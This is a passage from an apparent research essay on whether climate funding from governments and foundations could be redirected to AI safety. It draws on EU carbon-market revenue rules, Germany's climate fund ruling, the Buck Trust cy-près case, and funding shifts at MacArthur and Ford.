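Evidence about advocacy is more directly relevant to s. After the 2020 US election, Founders Pledge gave $850,000 to the Clean Air Task Force and $400,000 to Carbon180, which works on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Ackva told 80,000 Hours that the grants were meant to influence the coming infrastructure bills. One of those bills included $30 billion for clean energy provisions that the Clean Air Task Force had advocated for. If the $850,000 grant was responsible for even 0.1% of that sum, it moved $30 million, or about 35 times its cost.

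Founders Pledge has this kind of leverage in mind when it claims that millions in donations can unlock billions in government and private funding. But the 0.1% is invented, and the result is no more reliable than that number. Ackva and colleagues called it plausible that the two charities had significant influence, but didn't estimate what would have passed anyway. Moving $30 million is also worth less than $30 million of new climate work if the money would otherwise have gone to something useful.

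A later case has the same weakness. In 2025 Founders Pledge gave $1 million to DEPLOY/US, which coordinated eight right-of-centre groups defending the Loan Programs Office, a federal lender that helps bring new energy technologies to market. Congress kept the office, and Founders Pledge credits the campaign. But the Energy Secretary had also praised the office as lean and efficient, so it might have survived without the grant.

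Better evidence would come from comparing similar public programmes with and without privately funded advocates, and tracking their budgets and results. It would also help to know what governments do when private advisers lose their funding. If officials soon pay for the same advice elsewhere, that would support Grilo's presumption. Governments fund some criticism of themselves, through audit offices for example, so Ackva's "cannot" is too strong. Comparing how often such bodies and privately funded critics change policy would help estimate s.

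A donor can make a rougher check by asking whether a charity ever opposes the people who supply most of the money in its field. The forum page *Nuclear power advocacy an EA climate philanthropy mistake* contains a dispute over whether donors who support nuclear power duplicate what governments and companies already do. A funder replied that some of its grantees had opposed policies the industry wanted, such as insurance against cost overruns. Companies are unlikely to fund such opposition. By contrast, in *Three simple reasons why we think pro-nuclear climate philanthropy should triple*, Founders Pledge cites a pledge by 31 nations and major companies to triple nuclear power by 2050, and complains that philanthropy is lagging behind. That pledge alone doesn't show that donors would add anything.

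Grilo's presumption needs evidence as well. It assumes that governments will fund good projects that donors don't, but the research on grants and windfalls found that public budgets can take years to adjust. It may also apply too broadly, since governments that reliably funded whatever worked would fund AI safety too.

### What each position implies for climate

This example again assumes that climate change and AI safety are equally large and tractable problems. If climate philanthropy is 1 unit and other climate spending is 200 units, Coefficient Giving's 20-to-1 ratio of climate to AI safety philanthropy puts AI safety philanthropy at 0.05 units.

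Grilo's view, in its pure form, implies that a gift to AI safety does about 4,000 times as much good as one to climate (201 ÷ 0.05) if only philanthropists fund AI safety. If companies and governments spend nine times as much on AI safety as donors do, the AI safety total is 0.5 units and the ratio falls to about 400. Ackva's view gives a ratio of 20 if private money can influence the same share of each problem, or 10 if it can influence twice as large a share of the climate problem.

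It is hard to say which problem has the larger share. Climate donors can try to steer very large public budgets. AI safety donors have less public money to steer, but they can try to influence the rules for companies that spend far more than any donor.

The larger ratios apply to a donor whose climate gift would buy something governments and investors already buy, such as solar panels. For someone choosing between the Clean Air Task Force and a group that advises governments on AI, a ratio much closer to 20 is a better starting point.

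## How government climate budgets are tied to their purpose

Governments control far more climate money than philanthropists do, so a large transfer to AI safety would have to come mainly from public budgets. A government would need the legal authority and the will to make the transfer. Money labelled for climate is often less legally restricted than the label suggests, and governments have redirected it many times, though mostly to energy bills, public debt and other familiar needs.

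### Five ways of tying money to climate work

The simplest tie is an appropriation, which is a legislature's permission to spend a given sum on a given purpose. A ministry with an appropriation for heat pumps can't spend it on testing AI models. But an appropriation usually lasts only a year or so, and the legislature can give the same sum to something else in the next budget.

A legislature can also earmark the income from a tax or levy for a particular purpose. Haase, Velten and colleagues (2022), in *The use of auctioning revenues from the EU ETS for climate action*, distinguish two forms. Budgetary earmarking keeps the revenue apart from the state budget, while political earmarking only declares in law where the revenue should go. Politically earmarked revenue is mixed with the government's other income, so it is hard to tell what it paid for.

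A special fund, such as Germany's Climate and Transformation Fund, has its own accounts and a statute that lists what it may pay for. The German fund supports building renovation and electric-car charging, among other things, and parliament has to change the statute before the fund can pay for anything outside the list. Money committed by contract is even harder to redirect. Once the fund has promised a homeowner a grant for installing insulation, the government can't take the money back without breaking that promise.

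International pledges are usually the loosest way of tying climate money to its purpose. When a government promises climate aid to poorer countries, its legislature still has to appropriate the money, and may never do so. Breaking a pledge hurts the government diplomatically, but there may be no appropriated money to redirect.

The same money can be tied to its purpose in several ways. A euro from the EU's carbon market may come under EU spending rules, go into a national special fund and then be promised to a homeowner by contract. Anyone who wanted to redirect that euro to AI safety would have to deal with all three restrictions.

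### Revenue from the EU carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System, or ETS, makes power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments give some allowances away and auction the rest. According to the European Commission, the auctions raised more than €258 billion between 2013 and the end of 2025.

Under EU law before June 2023, member states were expected to spend at least half of their auction revenue on climate and energy. Since then, they have had to spend all of it, or an equivalent sum, on these purposes. The one exception is aid that compensates electricity-intensive companies for the higher power prices the carbon market causes.

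In 2024 the auctions raised €38.8 billion, of which €24.4 billion went directly to member states. The European Environment Agency traces most of the remainder to three EU funds:

- €6.3 billion went to the Modernisation Fund, which upgrades energy systems in poorer member states.
- €5.6 billion went to the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's programme for recovering from the pandemic.
- €2.4 billion went to the Innovation Fund, which supports new clean technology.

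Member states used €3.2 billion of their share to compensate electricity-intensive companies, which left €21.2 billion under the spending obligation. They reported that they had paid out €16.4 billion of this and committed another €0.5 billion, leaving about €4.3 billion. Governments may spend the revenue in later years, but they still owe the same amount of climate spending, so finance ministers can't claim the remainder as a surplus.

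The amended directive (EUR-Lex, 2023) lists the purposes that count, including renewable energy, power grids, forests, carbon capture, low-carbon transport, insulation, support for poorer households and retraining for workers. AI safety is not on the list, so a government couldn't count a grant to an AI testing institute towards the obligation.

### How existing spending satisfies the rule

A government can still use the auction money itself for almost anything. The directive requires states to spend the revenue "or the equivalent in financial value" on the listed purposes. It also counts a state as complying if it has policies of equal value that support those purposes, including regulations that lead others to pay.

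Suppose a government collects €1 billion from auctions and already spends €3 billion of ordinary tax revenue on railways, insulation and other eligible work. It can pay the €1 billion into its general budget, report €1 billion of the existing spending, and comply in full. It could then put the auction money into AI safety without cutting any climate programme. It could also cut its climate programmes from €3 billion to €1 billion and still comply.

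In general, let R be the auction revenue under the obligation and C all the spending that the government can count. The rule requires only that

C ≥ R

so it leaves C − R free for other uses. It becomes more demanding as carbon prices rise, because R rises too. Member states' total auction revenue grew from €5 billion in 2017 to €24 billion in 2024, which turned a minor obligation into a substantial one.

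Some governments could cut much of their climate spending without breaking the EU rule. *The study on the EU ETS revenue use for social justice* (Helak, Madej and colleagues, 2025) examined the five countries with the highest emissions in the system. Germany received €5.5 billion from the auctions in 2024 and reported €41 billion of climate and energy spending. The EU rule would have allowed it to cut that spending by more than €35 billion. German law and the choices of German politicians keep most of this money in climate work.

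To meet the EU rule, Poland also reports climate spending that never passes through its state budget. Its largest reported programme in 2021, 2022 and 2023 obliged energy companies to buy "green certificates" from producers of renewable electricity. The companies bear the cost, but Poland reports it as its own climate spending. Each euro reported this way frees a euro of public money from the rule.

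The table gives the position in all five countries, using figures from Helak and colleagues.

| Country | Auction revenue, 2024 | Where national rules send it | Domestic climate spending reported, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €5.5 billion | A special climate fund | 741% |
| Poland | €3.8 billion | The general budget | 95% |
| Spain | €2.6 billion | Climate and energy up to €1.1 billion, then the general budget | 96% |
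| Italy | €2.6 billion | Half to reducing public debt, half to three ministries | 2% |
| France | €1.5 billion | Home renovation up to €0.7 billion, then the general budget | 100% |

The last column does not reliably show what governments did with the money. France reaches 100% even though more than half of its revenue exceeds the cap and goes into the general budget. Italy's figure is 2% partly because its ministries wait at least two years for the money. One Italian energy-efficiency project reported in 2024 used revenue from 2014.

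The Commission says it closely monitors whether governments "genuinely" spend the revenue on the permitted purposes, which is difficult when the governments themselves can't trace it. Helak and colleagues found that the Polish authorities could not link particular revenue to particular programmes, and Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the reporting system made it impossible to evaluate the effect on emissions.

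### What governments did with the revenue

Under the older and weaker rule, a good deal of the money went to general government spending. Genicot's *WWF report exposes misuse of ETS revenues by EU Member States* describes an analysis by the environmental group WWF of the €88.5 billion that member states received from 2013 to 2021. Governments reported spending 71.9% on climate action, and the other €25 billion went to general expenditure. WWF judged that €12.4 billion of the reported climate spending had probably done nothing for the climate or had harmed it, which left 57.8% of the total for what it considered genuine climate action.

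Much of the €25 billion was presumably lawful, since the rule covered only half the revenue. WWF's further deduction depends on its view of what helps the climate, and a government that paid for efficient gas boilers might disagree. But the €25 billion comes from governments' own reports, so it is fairly strong evidence that they will use carbon revenue for other things when the law allows it.

In 2022, Poland's domestic budget law assigned about 41% of the auction revenue to holding down electricity prices, 39% to a COVID-19 fund and 20% to compensating energy-intensive industry. Poland's report to the European Commission for the same year listed transport, renewable energy and other low-carbon technologies. The national environment fund, which runs the country's best-known programmes for home renovation and solar panels, has received auction revenue for clean investment only once, in 2019.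 That transfer was about 1.2% of the auction revenue Poland collected from 2013 to 2023.

Italy revised its law in 2024 to reflect the new directive, but it still sends half of its revenue to a fund that pays down government bonds. Helak and colleagues point out that debt reduction is not an eligible purpose. Italy might be able to comply by reporting enough existing climate spending in place of that half, as other countries do, but it has not reported nearly enough.

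The 2023 reform seems to have changed reporting more than spending. Spain's reported share of revenue rose from 31% in 2023 to 96% in 2024, but the experts Helak and colleagues interviewed saw no clear change in national spending from the new rule. Germany didn't need to change anything because it already reported spending more than it received in revenue.

It is harder to measure how much climate spending the revenue adds. A government may put carbon revenue into home renovation and withdraw the same amount of tax money from it, much as some aid recipients did. The answer isn't clear even in France, which has good records. The budgets of French programmes that received auction revenue grew between 2020 and 2024, which suggests the revenue added something. But those programmes were already government priorities and also received money from elsewhere, so they might have grown anyway.

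The closest measured parallel is the American tobacco settlement, where Monica Singhal found that each dollar paid to the states raised their spending on tobacco control by 20 cents. If auction revenue worked the same way, the €24.4 billion that member states received in 2024 would have added about €5 billion to climate spending and nearly €20 billion to everything else. The climate share could well be higher, because the tobacco settlement did not require states to spend the money on tobacco control.

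Recent figures provide a rough check on how Spain's cap works. The country's main electricity programme received €1.1 billion of auction revenue in both 2023 and 2024, even though falling carbon prices helped to cut member states' total revenue by about a quarter. As long as revenue stays above the cap, the general budget absorbs any gain or loss from changes in carbon prices. Extra carbon revenue in Spain is therefore not earmarked, and the same is true in France. A Spanish finance minister could spend this extra revenue on AI safety without reducing the earmarked funds.

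The Commission wants to tighten these rules, and on 17 July 2026 it proposed reforming the carbon market (Dwyer, 2026, *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*). According to S&P Global, the proposal would make member states invest 50% of their national ETS revenue in the sectors that the ETS covers, such as power and heavy industry. The Commission expects this to add more than €100 billion of investment before the end of the decade. The Parliament Magazine's *3 things to know about the EU's carbon market overhaul* describes the requirement as a concession to European industry, after years in which governments often used the revenue to cover budget shortfalls.

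If the proposal becomes law, its effect on redirection will depend on whether governments can again count existing spending toward it. If they can, a country with large industrial subsidies might have to change very little. Otherwise, about half the revenue would become much harder to move, and the industrial companies that receive it would have a strong reason to defend it.

### The German ruling on the climate fund

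In November 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a transfer of €60 billion into the Climate and Transformation Fund. The ruling was much narrower than a general ban on governments moving money between causes.

The German constitution's "debt brake" limits the federal government's structural borrowing to 0.35% of GDP a year. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, and did so during the pandemic. The 2021 budget first allowed about €180 billion of borrowing, and a supplementary budget raised this to €240 billion. By the end of the year it was clear that the government would not need the extra €60 billion. A new coalition decided to keep the permission to borrow and use it for climate projects in later years. In February 2022 parliament retroactively amended the 2021 budget, which increased the climate fund from €42.6 billion to €102.6 billion.

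The coalition argued that the pandemic had weakened investment and that climate spending would help the economy recover. DW's *Germany's top court annuls move to repurpose COVID funding* (2023) quotes Mathias Middelberg, one of the opposition politicians who challenged the law, warning that any finance minister could otherwise run up unlimited debt in a crisis year and later spend it on completely different purposes.

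The court agreed with the opposition. Its press release, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023), gives three reasons, each sufficient to void the law:

1. Parliament had not shown a strong enough connection between the pandemic and the projects. The emergency was almost two years old by then, and the fund had chosen its programmes before the pandemic began.
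2. Permission to borrow in an emergency applies to a particular year. Parliament could not declare an emergency in 2021, borrow in later years, and count the debt against 2021.
3. Parliament has to pass a supplementary budget before the end of the year that it covers, and this one came after.

All three reasons concern emergency borrowing or the timing of budgets. None of them would stop parliament from voting this autumn to reduce next year's renovation grants and pay for AI testing out of ordinary tax revenue. If the money came from the climate fund, parliament would have to change the fund's statute, which it could also do by vote.

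The ruling also did not protect climate money, since the climate fund lost €60 billion. It would equally prevent a government from saving unused emergency credit for an AI safety fund. A future pandemic or war may let Germany borrow more, but only for measures that respond to that emergency, and only in the same year.

The budget deal that followed is better evidence about ordinary budget changes. Clean Energy Wire's *What the German top court's 'debt brake' ruling means for climate policy* (2024) reports that the deal cut the fund by about €12 billion in 2024 and €45 billion in the years to 2027. The government ended its subsidy for electric cars and cut its programme for nature-based climate protection from €5 billion to €3.5 billion. It kept its support for replacing fossil-fuel heating and its electricity relief for manufacturers. The government could therefore change its priorities within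 weeks, but it promised to honour all legally binding projects.

The €60 billion was permission to borrow, so when the court cancelled it, no money went to another cause. The cuts that followed mostly helped fill the gap. In 2025 the government changed course again and decided to give the climate fund €10 billion a year until 2029 from a new special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality.

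The government has already drawn on the fund's unspent money, which might otherwise have been an easier source to redirect. German federal auditors found that ministries had spent on average only 69% of the fund's annual allocation. The rest stayed in the fund's reserve, which the government relied on when the court took the credit away. By the start of 2025, only €317 million of the reserve was left.

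### Where the money goes when governments cut climate spending

A cut to climate spending can help fund other causes only if it frees money, and many recent American decisions did not. President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement in January 2025 and the UN climate convention a year later, but leaving a treaty doesn't by itself free any part of a budget. His administration also cancelled about $4 billion of outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries. Most of that was a 2023 pledge that depended on Congress providing the money, so no department gained $4 billion to spend on something else.

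The American tax law of July 2025 ended or shortened tax credits for electric cars, wind and solar power. Congress used the savings to offset part of the cost of tax cuts. Because the law as a whole increased federal borrowing, none of the savings were left for new programmes.

In February 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for a larger defence budget. Britain funds its international climate projects from the aid budget, so they now compete with health programmes and disaster relief for a smaller total. The announcement did not settle how much climate work would lose. But the government had chosen where the savings would go before it made the cut, so an AI safety institute asking for a share afterwards would have been too late.

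Research budgets come closest to a direct exchange between climate and AI. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. It named climate and clean energy among the fields to cut, and said it would keep funding for AI and quantum computing research at its current level. Congress later rejected most of the cut.

Even if Congress had accepted the proposal, AI research would have avoided a cut but gained no money from climate research. AI research is also much broader than AI safety. The foundation has funded some safety research, which Grilo included in his count of AI safety spending, but an AI budget can stay the same or grow without any increase in work to prevent severe harm.

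Germany's climate fund is a clearer example of climate money moving towards computing. Its statute allows some spending on wider industrial policy, including microelectronics. The government set aside €10 billion from the fund's 2024–2027 budget for an Intel chip factory in Magdeburg, though Intel cancelled the project before receiving the money. *The Constitutional Court deprives the government of €60 billion earmarked for transformation*, from the Polish research institute OSW, also lists a Dresden factory for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the fund's projects. After the Constitutional Court's ruling, the government protected its semiconductor programmes but cut several climate programmes.

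The German case meets the legal condition and shows that a government was willing to use a climate fund for another purpose. But the money was for chip factories. Chips have many uses, and those used for AI support AI development rather than AI safety. Chip factories also have large companies lobbying for them and bring jobs to a region, which makes them more useful to a politician seeking votes than a public institute that tests AI models.

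### Clean technology and digital spending in the next EU budget

The EU's 2028–2034 budget may bring climate and AI spending closer together. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund that would support clean technology, digital technology, health, defence and space. Agence Europe's *Commission considers compelling Member States to use ETS revenues for decarbonisation* reports that the fund could also include a €100 billion Industrial Decarbonisation Bank, which would pay for cleaner factories.

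The European Commission proposed separate sections for the clean transition and digital technology, each with its own budget, so putting them in one fund would not make the money interchangeable. How easily officials could move money between them depends on the final regulation, which the European Parliament and national governments have to agree. Moving a few billion euros within the fund is probably easier than closing a climate programme and starting an AI programme elsewhere in the EU budget, because the same officials and committees would oversee both sections.

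The more serious difficulty is that the money would go to the digital section, which is mainly meant to make European companies more competitive by funding areas such as chips, computing capacity and wider use of AI. Safety testing might qualify for some of the money but would have to compete with all of these. Campaigners for AI safety would therefore gain more from getting safety research written into the digital section's purposes than from moving clean-technology money into it.

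## Foundations: legal purposes, programme cycles and changes of course

Foundations hold much less climate money than governments do, but they need far fewer people to agree before moving it. A board of trustees can close a climate programme without winning an election or amending a statute. How free the board is to redirect the money depends mostly on its source and the conditions attached to it.

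### Restricted gifts and cy-près

A charity's trustees can't lawfully spend outside its mandate, but some mandates are broad. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Work*, a page on how this large Chicago funder chooses its programmes, gives its mission as building "a more just, verdant, and peaceful world", which would cover AI safety about as well as climate change. A charity whose founding documents mention only climate change would have to amend them before it could fund AI safety.

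A donor can also restrict a single gift, by writing into a will or a trust deed what the recipient may do with it. The restriction binds the recipient even if its own mandate is broad, and it usually outlives the donor. Trustees who want to escape it can ask a court to apply cy-près, a doctrine whose name comes from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, a history of a famous American case, sets out the usual test. The court has to find that:

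1. it is, or has become, impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out the donor's particular purpose; and
2. the donor had a more general intention to give to charity.

If both hold, the court directs the money to another purpose within that general intention.

Suppose someone left $50 million in trust for work on climate change, and the trustees later decided that AI safety was a better use for it. Even if the will showed a general charitable intention, they would have to persuade a court that spending the money on climate had become impracticable. That would be very hard while the world still emits greenhouse gases and there are climate projects to fund. If they succeeded, a court looking for a purpose close to the donor's would probably choose air pollution control or flood relief long before AI safety.

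### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left her estate in trust to help the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. Much of the estate was oil company stock, which the tax authorities valued at about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company, and the trust's shares became worth $253 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which makes grants across five Bay Area counties, was responsible for giving away the income.

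According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation now had roughly $30 million a year that it could spend only in Marin, three times what it was spending in its other four counties combined. Marin had the area's lowest unemployment. It also had 7% of the area's people, so the grants came to about 40 times as much per resident as in the other counties. One $20,000 Marin grant went to a homeowners' association to hire a swimming coach.

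Like most community foundations, the foundation had given itself a variance power, which allowed it to change the purpose of a gift without going to court. Community foundations adopted such powers because they feared the "dead hand" of donors whose instructions no longer made sense. In San Francisco, using the power required a unanimous vote of the committee that distributed the grants. In January 1984 four members voted to loosen the Marin restriction, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation never used the power. Dale thinks using it would quite probably have led to a lawsuit anyway.

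The majority went to court instead. They asked for permission to spend an unspecified part of the income in the other four counties after three more years. They argued that the trust's size, Marin's wealth and the greater needs nearby made the restriction "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient", but they did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs. Their case was a local version of the reallocation argument's first premise, that the next dollar would do more good somewhere else. The judge, Homer Thompson, refused to hear evidence about needs in the other counties.

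The foundation's opponents could also quote its own files against it. In January 1983 its director, Martin Paley, wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin substantially exceeded the trust's income and would continue to for at least five years. A consultant the foundation hired concluded that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. Trustees of a climate bequest would have the same difficulty, because climate charities argue in nearly everything they publish that they could use more money.

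To show that the restriction was inefficient, the foundation had to call its own staff to testify that grants they had made in Marin did less good than grants elsewhere would have done. Its lawyer maintained that the witnesses had praised the Marin grants and criticised only the restriction. The recipients heard criticism of the grants themselves, and several who had stayed out of the dispute joined the campaign to remove the foundation as trustee. In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned from the trust. Some of its allies continued the case, so the judge had to rule, and in August he held that cy-près did not apply. The trust paid all the lawyers' fees, which came to more than $12 million. Paley lost his job and the foundation laid off more than half its staff.

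The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because nobody appealed the trial judge's decision. Dale argues that the petition failed because the doctrine was already narrow, and that the foundation knew this. As early as 1979, its outside law firm had warned in a memorandum that no American court had yet applied cy-près so liberally. Dale was describing the law in 1987, and legislatures can widen it, as Britain's did in 1960. A court in another place or decade might be more generous. But the San Francisco Foundation asked only to spend part of the income on the same sorts of charity a few miles away. Trustees who wanted to turn a climate bequest into AI safety grants would be asking for much more.

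Mrs Buck's will restricted where her money could be spent far more than what it could be spent on. It allowed almost any charitable work in Marin, and Dale notes that the benefits could extend beyond the county. An AI safety institute with an office in Marin could therefore have applied for funding without a court having to change the will. The trustees of a climate gift can often spend it anywhere in the world, but usually only on climate, which makes it harder to redirect to AI safety than Mrs Buck's money would have been.

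Trustees who have the power to vary a gift may still be afraid to use it. Three months after the ruling, the community foundations' national body ran an advertisement for donations that promised donors a gift would always carry out "the purpose you originally established" and did not mention variance powers. The San Francisco Foundation says its fund committee now adheres strictly to what donors intended. Dale knew of no data on whether redirecting old gifts deters new donors, but foundations that depend on new gifts have behaved as though it does.

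### Money that a board or a donor can steer

The largest foundations mostly don't have this problem, because they draw on endowments rather than new gifts. The Ford Foundation has an $18 billion endowment and expects to award about $700 million in 2027 (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*). Its trustees gave it the task of advancing democracy in 1950, and its leaders reorganised it around inequality in 2015. When they returned to democracy in 2026, they did not have to convince a judge that fighting inequality had become impossible. If Ford's trustees wanted to spend a tenth of its grants on AI safety, they would almost certainly be free to do so.

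Foundations can redirect only money they haven't yet promised. In November 2026 the Ford Foundation (2026) committed to putting at least half of its programme budget into general operating support lasting three to five years, which a charity can spend on whatever it needs rather than on a named project. If such grants last four years on average and their start dates are evenly spread, only about a quarter will come up for renewal in any one year. Flexible grants also give recipients some of the choice. A climate charity will still spend the money on climate, but a university centre or think tank that studies several subjects could move staff from climate to AI without asking Ford.

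Other organisations work on both problems but keep the money separate. Founders Pledge runs a Climate Fund, managed by Johannes Ackva, and a separate Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that covers nuclear war, pandemics and unsafe AI. According to Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026), the Climate Fund has received more than $178 million, including $60 million from an anonymous donor in 2026, the third consecutive year of very large anonymous support.

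The fund readily moves money between climate projects. When war between the United States and Iran upset energy markets in 2026, its staff used a new model to estimate how much of their grantmaking should shift towards Europe. They are also paying for research at Tsinghua University on running old coal plants on low-carbon heat, partly because China produces nearly a third of the world's emissions and receives less than 6% of climate philanthropy. People who recommend AI safety also reason that neglected work offers high returns. But Ackva's team applies this reasoning only to climate projects, presumably because donors gave the $178 million for climate. A manager who came to prefer AI safety could hardly give the donors' money to Redwood Research.

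The fund has little money to pass on because it aims to spend every donation within a year, so the important decision is the donor's earlier choice of fund. Founders Pledge lets any donor support any of its funds, and its announcement lists the catastrophic-risk fund after a long appeal for climate donations. The announcement does not encourage climate donors to switch, and it does not include figures for how many have switched or support both. Even one donor switching could matter a good deal, since a gift of $60 million would equal roughly a tenth of the AI safety philanthropy that Coefficient Giving's ratio implied for 2024.

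### How three large funders left or reshaped climate work

MacArthur's climate programme is ending on a date the foundation planned years ago. When Julia Stasch took over as president in 2014, the foundation had 18 programmes. She replaced many of them with a few "Big Bets", large efforts that would run for a limited time. When she left in 2019, the foundation was closing 13 areas of work. Climate Solutions was the biggest bet. Her successor, John Palfrey, has written that each bet was "time-limited from its outset" and that the endings don't reflect a lack of appreciation for the work.

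The table shows the endings alongside the programmes MacArthur has started since. The grant totals, from Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, run to early 2024, so the final sums for the last two programmes will be higher.

| Year | Big Bet ending | Grants by early 2024 | Recipients | New programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nuclear Challenges | $130.2 million | 94 | – |
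| 2024 | On Nigeria | $139.5 million | 124 | Local News |
| 2025 | Criminal Justice | $323.1 million | 127 | Native Self-Determination; AI Opportunity |
| 2026 | Climate Solutions | $458.7 million | 138 | More to come |

MacArthur's exit from climate funding has been gradual. Staff began telling recipients about the end of the bets in 2021 and announced it publicly in September 2022, four years before the climate programme was due to close. They have offered final "tie-off" grants and looked for other funders to fill the gaps. Some of the last money is staying in the field. The MacArthur Foundation's *More than $6 Million in Support of Climate Journalism* describes a set of grants to newsrooms as part of the programme's legacy.

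MacArthur may continue to fund climate work after the programme ends. The foundation says it won't revive a strategy that has ended, though new work may be related to the old. Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy he was "confident" that it would still be in the climate field after 2026, with a different strategy. One recipient, Chéri Smith of the Alliance for Tribal Clean Energy, expected the same. MacArthur had already helped her group win $1.5 million from a separate joint fund. It would be wrong to record the closure as $458.7 million leaving climate, because most of that money has already been spent on climate and some of the funding that follows may be too.

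Ford's last two changes of course each came with a new president. Darren Walker took over in 2013 and turned the foundation towards inequality. Heather Gerken had been president for less than a year when the Ford Foundation (2026) announced seven new funding areas on 22 October: democratic governance, inclusive economies, information, safety and justice, gender equality, global cooperation and racial justice. None is for climate, although the foundation listed "Natural Resources and Climate Justice" among its programmes in 2025.

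The future of the climate grants is not yet known. Ford's officials wouldn't tell the Associated Press which of the foundation's more than 2,300 grantees will lose funding, and Nick Turner, who runs its programmes, said it was "too early to say" (*The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*). From January 2027 its programme staff will work in three temporary units. One will design the new strategies, another will keep grants going in the meantime, and a third will handle what Ford calls the "responsible sunsetting" of old areas.

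Some of the climate work may survive under another name. The description of the global cooperation area mentions climate change, and Gerken told the Associated Press that protecting the climate depends on a working democracy. The Ford Foundation describes the problem behind its international climate work as companies extracting minerals, timber and fossil fuels from the land of rural and Indigenous communities, which bear the damage and see few of the benefits. Because that work was never mainly about engineering, similar grants could fit under inclusive economies or global cooperation. The Center for Evaluation Innovation's *2025 Evaluation Roundtable Ford Foundation Teaching Case* (2025) reports that Ford still had an international programme on natural resources and climate change after Walker's overhaul, which reorganised the foundation around the causes of inequality.

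Living donors can change course much faster. Bill Gates founded Breakthrough Energy, a group of organisations that invested in clean technology and campaigned for policies to support it. In 2025 it suffered what Founders Pledge calls an "unexpected collapse", and groups that had lobbied for American energy innovation lost much of their funding. In a public memo that October, Gates argued that climate policy should aim first at improving lives in poor countries, and he defended spending on health and farming there, neither of which is close to AI safety.

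Founders Pledge responded by helping to set up the Innovation Initiative, which kept the coalition of policy groups working together. Other climate donors paid for it. So when a large funder leaves climate, the field may lose less than the funder withdrew, because donors committed to climate replace some of the money. Those donors then have less to give to other climate projects, so part of the loss falls on projects that the departing funder never supported.

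### Whether a climate dollar became an AI dollar

MacArthur comes closest to having switched funding from climate to AI. It is closing a large climate programme and has opened one on AI, both funded from the same endowment. But AI Opportunity began in 2025, while Climate Solutions was still running. The programme that ended that year was Criminal Justice, so one could just as well attribute the AI funding to that closure.

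Because money in an endowment is fungible, whether MacArthur has moved funding from climate to AI depends on how much it would have given to climate if it had never taken an interest in AI. Climate Solutions averaged about $50 million a year. Suppose the foundation replaces it with $30 million a year of new climate work and spends $20 million a year on AI. If it would otherwise have put all $50 million into climate, then $20 million a year has moved from climate to AI. If it would otherwise have spent that $20 million on local news, the AI money has come from journalism instead. The accounts would look identical in both cases. MacArthur's announcements don't connect the two budgets, and only people involved in the board's decisions could say what the foundation would otherwise have done.

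Either way, the money didn't go to AI safety. AI Opportunity is about the economy and the workforce. The MacArthur Foundation's *Director, AI Opportunity*, a recruitment notice for its director, lists young people in Chicago, AI that communities help to develop, and uses of AI by nonprofits. None of these is AI safety work. Of the three conditions for redirection, MacArthur met two, because it had the authority to move the money and was willing to start something new, but the money went elsewhere.

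The same is largely true of Humanity AI, the biggest joint effort by established foundations. Its ten funders include MacArthur, Ford and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a long-standing climate funder. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the funders will spend $500 million over five years, an average of $10 million a year each. They chose five subjects: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

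Security sounds the most promising for AI safety. The announcement mentions risks to national security and people's physical safety, and says that funders should hold companies that build AI to the highest standards. A grant to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen might fit, but the announcement's examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about loans. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for $10 million of grants to community-led projects, and limited them to education, labour and the arts.

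It is also unclear how much of the $500 million is new. Part will go through a pooled fund, and the rest will be "aligned" grants that each foundation makes from its own portfolio. A foundation that already paid for research on automation and jobs could presumably count some of that spending. The coalition's announcement doesn't identify which budgets will supply the money, so Packard's membership isn't evidence that it has cut climate grants to pay for AI. A foundation of Packard's size could probably join at $10 million a year without closing any programmes.

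Some grants fit both climate and AI, which makes it hard to measure how much money moves between the two fields. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has committed $75.8 million to AI for public purposes, and the recipients include a group that builds tools for modelling carbon in the ocean. A table of grants by subject could list that group's grant as AI funding, although it pays for climate work done with better software. If climate funders relabelled enough of their grants this way, climate giving would seem to fall and AI giving to rise, without any additional money going to AI safety.

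These foundations have approached AI through the subjects they already cared about. MacArthur has long had a special commitment to Chicago, and Ford is asking how technology affects democracy, so it was natural for them to start with present social effects. They probably did so more because of their mandates than because they judged catastrophic risk unimportant. MacArthur, after all, spent $130.2 million on nuclear risk through its Big Bet and had funded work on international security since the 1980s.

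But the nuclear programme suggests how an AI safety programme might fare at MacArthur. The foundation left the nuclear field after the evaluation that found no clear path to the programme's long-term goals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought five to ten years was too little time to expect a breakthrough on nuclear material. An evaluator would see the same weakness in much AI safety work, because success means that a disaster doesn't happen. A foundation that wants measurable results within a decade may fund job training more readily than AI safety.

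### How often funders move, and when

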